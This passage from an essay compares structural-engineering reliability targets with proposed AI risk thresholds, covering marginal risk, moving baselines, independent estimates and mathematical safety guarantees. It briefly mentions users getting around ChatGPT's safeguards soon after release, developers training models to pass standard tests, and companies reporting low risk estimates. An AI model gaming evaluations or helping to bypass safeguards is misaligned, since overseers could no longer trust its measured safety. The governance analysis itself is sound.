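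Structural codes are a much larger precedent. A designer who multiplies the snow load by 1.5 is using a target index indirectly. The committees considered the target when they set the factors, but did not rely on it alone. The design value method gave 1.95 for a typical variable load, but the committees kept 1.5 in EN 1990, mostly because of long experience with it.

The comparison is weaker for how rule-writers derive the check from the target. A committee can calculate β for hundreds of members that only just pass, because it has formulas for their strength and statistics for their loads. Nobody can do the same for an AI model that scores just below a capability threshold. The EU's Code of Practice does require a safety margin to cover weak testing, later gains in ability and failing safeguards, but Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave it out. Structural engineers base the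 size of the margin on the measured scatter of loads and strengths, and AI developers have no equivalent measurement.

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) try to supply the missing calculation for cyberattacks. They estimate the yearly damage from each type of attack much as Murray and colleagues do, then subtract the damage that would happen without AI. They multiply the result by a factor that depends on how the company releases the model. The factor is 1 for a model that anyone can use through the company's servers and lower if only approved customers have access. It can be higher than 1 for an open-weight model, which people can download and strip of its safeguards.

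An attack's chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, so small improvements at every stage can greatly increase it. If an attack has four stages, each with a 50% chance of success, it succeeds about 6% of the time. If AI raises each chance to 60%, it succeeds about 13% of the time, and the expected harm roughly doubles.

The researchers assumed all the values in their calculation and offer them as an illustration, not as a basis for release decisions. When they tried the same method on biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any number. The attempt was still useful because it showed which evidence was missing.

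### Who makes the estimate

A strict limit gives companies a reason to report low estimates. Structural engineers could face the same temptation, since choosing a lognormal distribution instead of a normal one made a steel rod look 180 times safer. However, committees set the partial safety factors for ordinary buildings, so the designer doesn't choose the distribution. The JCSS also publishes standard models, and Denmark prescribes the types of distribution for anyone who calculates β directly.

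AI companies mostly choose their own tests, run them and interpret the results. Hiring outside assessors doesn't necessarily make the testing independent. Ziosi and colleagues cite studies of early audits in which the developer selected and paid the assessor, decided what the assessor would examine, and in some cases could block the publication of bad results.

Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing an estimate among several people so that none of them controls the total. For a biological attack, separate assessors could judge how much AI helps with developing the idea, acquiring materials, scaling up production, formulation and release. If AI doubled the chance of success at each of the five stages, the overall chance would be 32 times higher. But if each assessor were slightly too optimistic and reported an increase of 1.5 times, the combined estimate would be only 7.6 times. Dividing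 the work makes deliberate manipulation harder, but the error from a bias that all the assessors share grows with every stage.

Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum standard for all companies and a shared procedure for measuring whether a model meets it. A company could still set stricter limits. Company policies are now hard to compare. OpenAI's "High" threshold and Google DeepMind's only cyber threshold describe roughly the same danger, while version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's policy 0% on stating the risk it would tolerate as a numerical probability and severity.

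A shared procedure would serve the same purpose as the JCSS's standard models, but it would be harder to write. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the EU's Code of Practice requires "state of the art" risk modelling, although experts don't agree on what that is. They also list who should build and check the risk models as an open question. Another difficulty is that a developer can train a model to do well on a standard test, while a structural designer has no control over how much snow falls.

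Even a wrong standard model could make companies' estimates comparable. But in the example of the two steel rods, the choice of distribution changed which rod looked safer. A regulator with a poor standard model might therefore approve the more dangerous of two AI systems.

### What accepted practice could AI use?

The first structural targets came from buildings whose safety people already accepted. That method needs a long record of similar things, and general-purpose AI doesn't have one. Suppose such models have been in wide use for four years without a catastrophe. If the risk were the same every year, this would show with 95% confidence only that the annual probability is below 53%, because

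0.47⁴ = 0.05

Even that is too generous, since the newest models can do things that the older ones couldn't.

The method works better where AI takes over an activity that already has a safety record. For driving, the EU based its suggested limit on accidents with ordinary vehicles.

Cybercrime also existed before AI, but the damage it causes is uncertain. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of $500 billion a year worldwide, with a likely range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. A rule that AI may add at most 1% would allow $5 billion of extra damage a year on the central estimate, and between $1 billion and $10 billion across the range. In 2024, Americans and others reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI. With that figure as the baseline, the same rule would allow $166 million, about a thirtieth of the $5 billion.

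A regulator could instead copy another industry's limits. Many industries limit each person's risk of death to about 1 in a million a year, but their limits for large accidents vary much more. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable annual probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 10⁻⁶, a British figure for transporting dangerous substances, to 10⁻¹¹, a Swiss figure for fixed installations and tunnels. Some of the difference may come from what each rule covers, but an AI regulator could still cite respectable precedents for limits that differ by a factor of 100,000.

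Cost-benefit analysis is the remaining option. The shipping industry has used a version based on how many deaths society seems to tolerate in aviation for a given economic benefit. It measures benefit by company revenue, which would leave out much of the value of a scientific discovery made with AI. Koessler and colleagues think AI may still need cost-benefit analysis, because its benefits could be unlike those of any other industry. The result would also depend on how the regulator measures harm. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that people may accept a different level of risk if the measure is quality of life instead of the number of deaths.

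Agreement among engineers was enough to set the American structural target reliability index of 3.0. For AI, Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimate claim to set limits, and they point out that the American nuclear regulator consulted the public on its safety goals.

### Marginal risk and moving baselines

Many AI developers estimate marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to some baseline. The argument for this is strongest for open-weight models. If a new model can only do what cheap existing tools already do, blocking it takes away its benefits and prevents almost no harm. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends this comparison and reserves the most intensive checks for open models more capable than the best closed ones. It also warns that a comparison made at release misses later dangers, since users can retrain an open model and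 weaken its safeguards.

Koessler and colleagues also prefer marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, as long as the limit is an absolute amount rather than a percentage, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. But they find it unclear whether the baseline should include existing AI systems. If companies also include the models they expect competitors to release in the baseline, each could behave recklessly because it assumes the others will.

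Ziosi and colleagues call the danger of a moving baseline a "boiling frog" problem, in which total risk rises without anyone noticing. The table shows how this could happen if each new model is allowed to raise the risk by 10%, with the risk without AI set to 1.

| Number of releases | Each compared with the previous model | Each compared with a world without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
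| 5 | 1.61 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.10 |
| 20 | 6.73 | 1.10 |

Every release in the middle column complies with the rule, yet the risk ends up almost seven times as high. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* avoids this by always starting from an estimate of what the risk would be without AI. Even a fixed baseline isn't enough if the rule applies to each company separately, because ten companies that each add 10% would together double the risk.

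European transport rules have long used a similar comparison, under which a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing ones. This works better for railways than for AI because existing railway systems have known accident records. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the baseline for many AI systems is a human or automated system that was never formally certified. Showing that a new model is no worse than such a baseline doesn't show that it is safe.

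Calibration to past practice could also have made buildings gradually less safe. Members designed under the Eurocodes have fifty-year β values from 2.4 to 4.5. If a committee took the lowest value as its next target, as Nowak and Kaszyńska suggest for structures with a good record, the new designs would again vary around the target. Some would fall below it, and the next committee would start from an even lower value. Fixed numbers prevent this. EN 1990 has kept 3.8 as its central value through two generations, and the Dutch rules for existing buildings include a limit on individual risk that doesn't depend on past practice.

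### Reliable parts and safe systems

System safety is a branch of engineering that studies accidents as the result of a whole system, including its operators and the organisation that runs it. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) uses this approach to argue that much AI safety work confuses reliability with safety. A highly accurate facial recognition system can be dangerous if a government uses it to persecute a minority. Aviation can be safe despite unreliable weather forecasts because fresh measurements correct them and pilots know how to handle sudden changes.

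Both situations occur in buildings. The floor beams of a house may have a β well above the target but could still fail if the owner turns the house into a library. A frame that can carry its load after losing a column may be safe even if one of its columns is weak.

Structural codes can set targets for single members because the use of a building is usually known and a broken column is nearly always dangerous. The uses of a general-purpose model are much harder to predict, and many of its errors are harmless. A model that follows every instruction correctly will write working malware for someone who asks for it, so a limit on how often it makes mistakes would miss some of the worst outcomes. This objection applies less to the risk thresholds that Koessler and colleagues propose, which limit harm and so take account of attackers and society's defences. But regulators would need much more information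 to check such a limit than to count a model's errors.

*CENTRY* (2026) proposes a compromise, a "risk budget" that limits how much each component of an AI system may add to the expected harm. Structural codes do something similar when they give fixed shares of β to loads and resistance. The American rules for rocket launches moved in the opposite direction, replacing separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. Separate limits let each specialist work alone, but a single limit also covers combinations of hazards, which system-safety engineers would expect to cause many accidents.

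Dobbe concludes that safety-critical work often calls for simpler, specialised models instead of general-purpose ones. In his view, developers can't make a model safe in isolation, because its safety depends on where and how people use it. A building similarly needs a new calculation when its use changes. If regulators applied that rule to AI, a company that connected a chatbot to a hospital's equipment would need a new assessment, even if the model hadn't changed.

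### Mathematical guarantees

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want stronger evidence than estimates. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, they call for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. Their approach needs a mathematical description of how the system affects the world (the world model), a precise statement of which effects are acceptable, and a program that proves the system causes only those effects. If a full proof isn't possible, the program could prove an upper limit on the probability of harm. Ideally, society would decide the acceptable limits through public deliberation.

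They argue that tests alone can't provide this assurance. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They compare AI with bridges. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

The bridge example is better evidence for good theory than for numerical targets. Committees began to publish target indices only in the 1970s, about a century after those bridges were built, so engineers probably achieved much of the improvement without them. Even the modern observed failure rate could be as high as 4 in 10,000 a year, which is 80 times the JCSS target for main bridges, though the target applies to a calculated probability that excludes design mistakes and the observed rate includes them.

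Any safety proof also depends on the accuracy of its world model. If the model has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of being wrong at each step of a task, a proof that the system is safe would hold in reality with a probability of at least 99% over 1,000 steps, but this minimum falls to about 37% over 100,000 steps. A β has the same weakness, since it is correct only if the assumed distributions are correct.

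Critics say the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. They also argue that an AI system able to reliably carry out dangerous plans would show that accurate models are possible. This argument is the weakest, because a system could predict the world well without giving people a model they could inspect. It could also do great damage with a crude plan.

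### Why imprecise targets work for buildings

National targets for the one-year reliability index β have ranged from 3.1 to 5.0, and many designs miss the target in their own code. Yet engineers have not reported more collapses where the rules are weaker. This could mean that the exact target matters little, or that other safeguards prevent most failures.

There is strong evidence that safeguards other than the numerical target matter. Human error causes most reported failures, so a higher target would prevent few of them. Independent checks, cautious snow maps and frames that can spread load around a damaged column also protect buildings whose calculated β is low. The lack of extra collapses is weaker evidence, because differences between the rules would cause too few extra collapses to notice.

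A rough target is also good enough for a building on economic grounds. As the cost formula showed, missing the optimum adds little to the total cost, because a slightly deeper beam is cheap. The extra cost of a miss of a given size depends on the price of added safety, not on the cost of a collapse, so in principle a rough target could also be good enough for AI disasters.

Numerical failure targets are harder to apply to AI because engineers know how much safety a deeper beam adds, while AI developers don't know how much a given safeguard reduces the risk of a disaster. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) makes a similar point about safety research, arguing that measuring how much it reduces the danger would make it practical to promise both a ceiling on risk and a deadline for development. Without such measurements, a company that misses its target can't tell whether the mistake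 is minor or very serious.

### Limits for rare disasters

The JCSS gives no target for structures whose failure would be extremely costly, and recommends a full cost-benefit analysis instead. An AI disaster on the scale of a pandemic would belong in this group. Target indices for offices and bridges are therefore a poor guide to such risks, and nuclear power is a closer comparison.

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, the first large-scale attempt to calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. The study broke an accident down into smaller events and combined their probabilities. For example, if a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the emergency cooling fails in 1 of 100 such cases and the containment fails in 1 of 10 of those, a release of radiation should happen about once in a million years. This method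 can estimate the probability of a disaster that nobody has observed, but only if analysts know the ways in which the plant can fail.

Jackson and colleagues argue that this condition doesn't hold for the most advanced AI, because such systems work in open-ended settings and people can't list their failures in advance. An adaptation of the nuclear method for AI therefore gives broad bands of risk and records the assumptions behind them, instead of calculating a single probability.

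A limit on catastrophic risk also needs a reference period. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines a ceiling on the risk in each month of AI development. A ceiling of 1% a month sounds strict, but over three years it allows a total risk of

1 − e^(−0.36) = 30%

In the paper's scenario, the monthly ceiling would allow a total risk of up to 77%, although the simulated risk was only 2% to 8%. A limit on total risk over the whole period would avoid this problem.

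Another proposal is for independent assessors to estimate each company's risk and for the government to cap it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a scenario in which such a system lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Both figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they don't show that a cap would work. Even in this favourable scenario, the remaining risk is far above any limit regulators accept for a nuclear plant or an aircraft.
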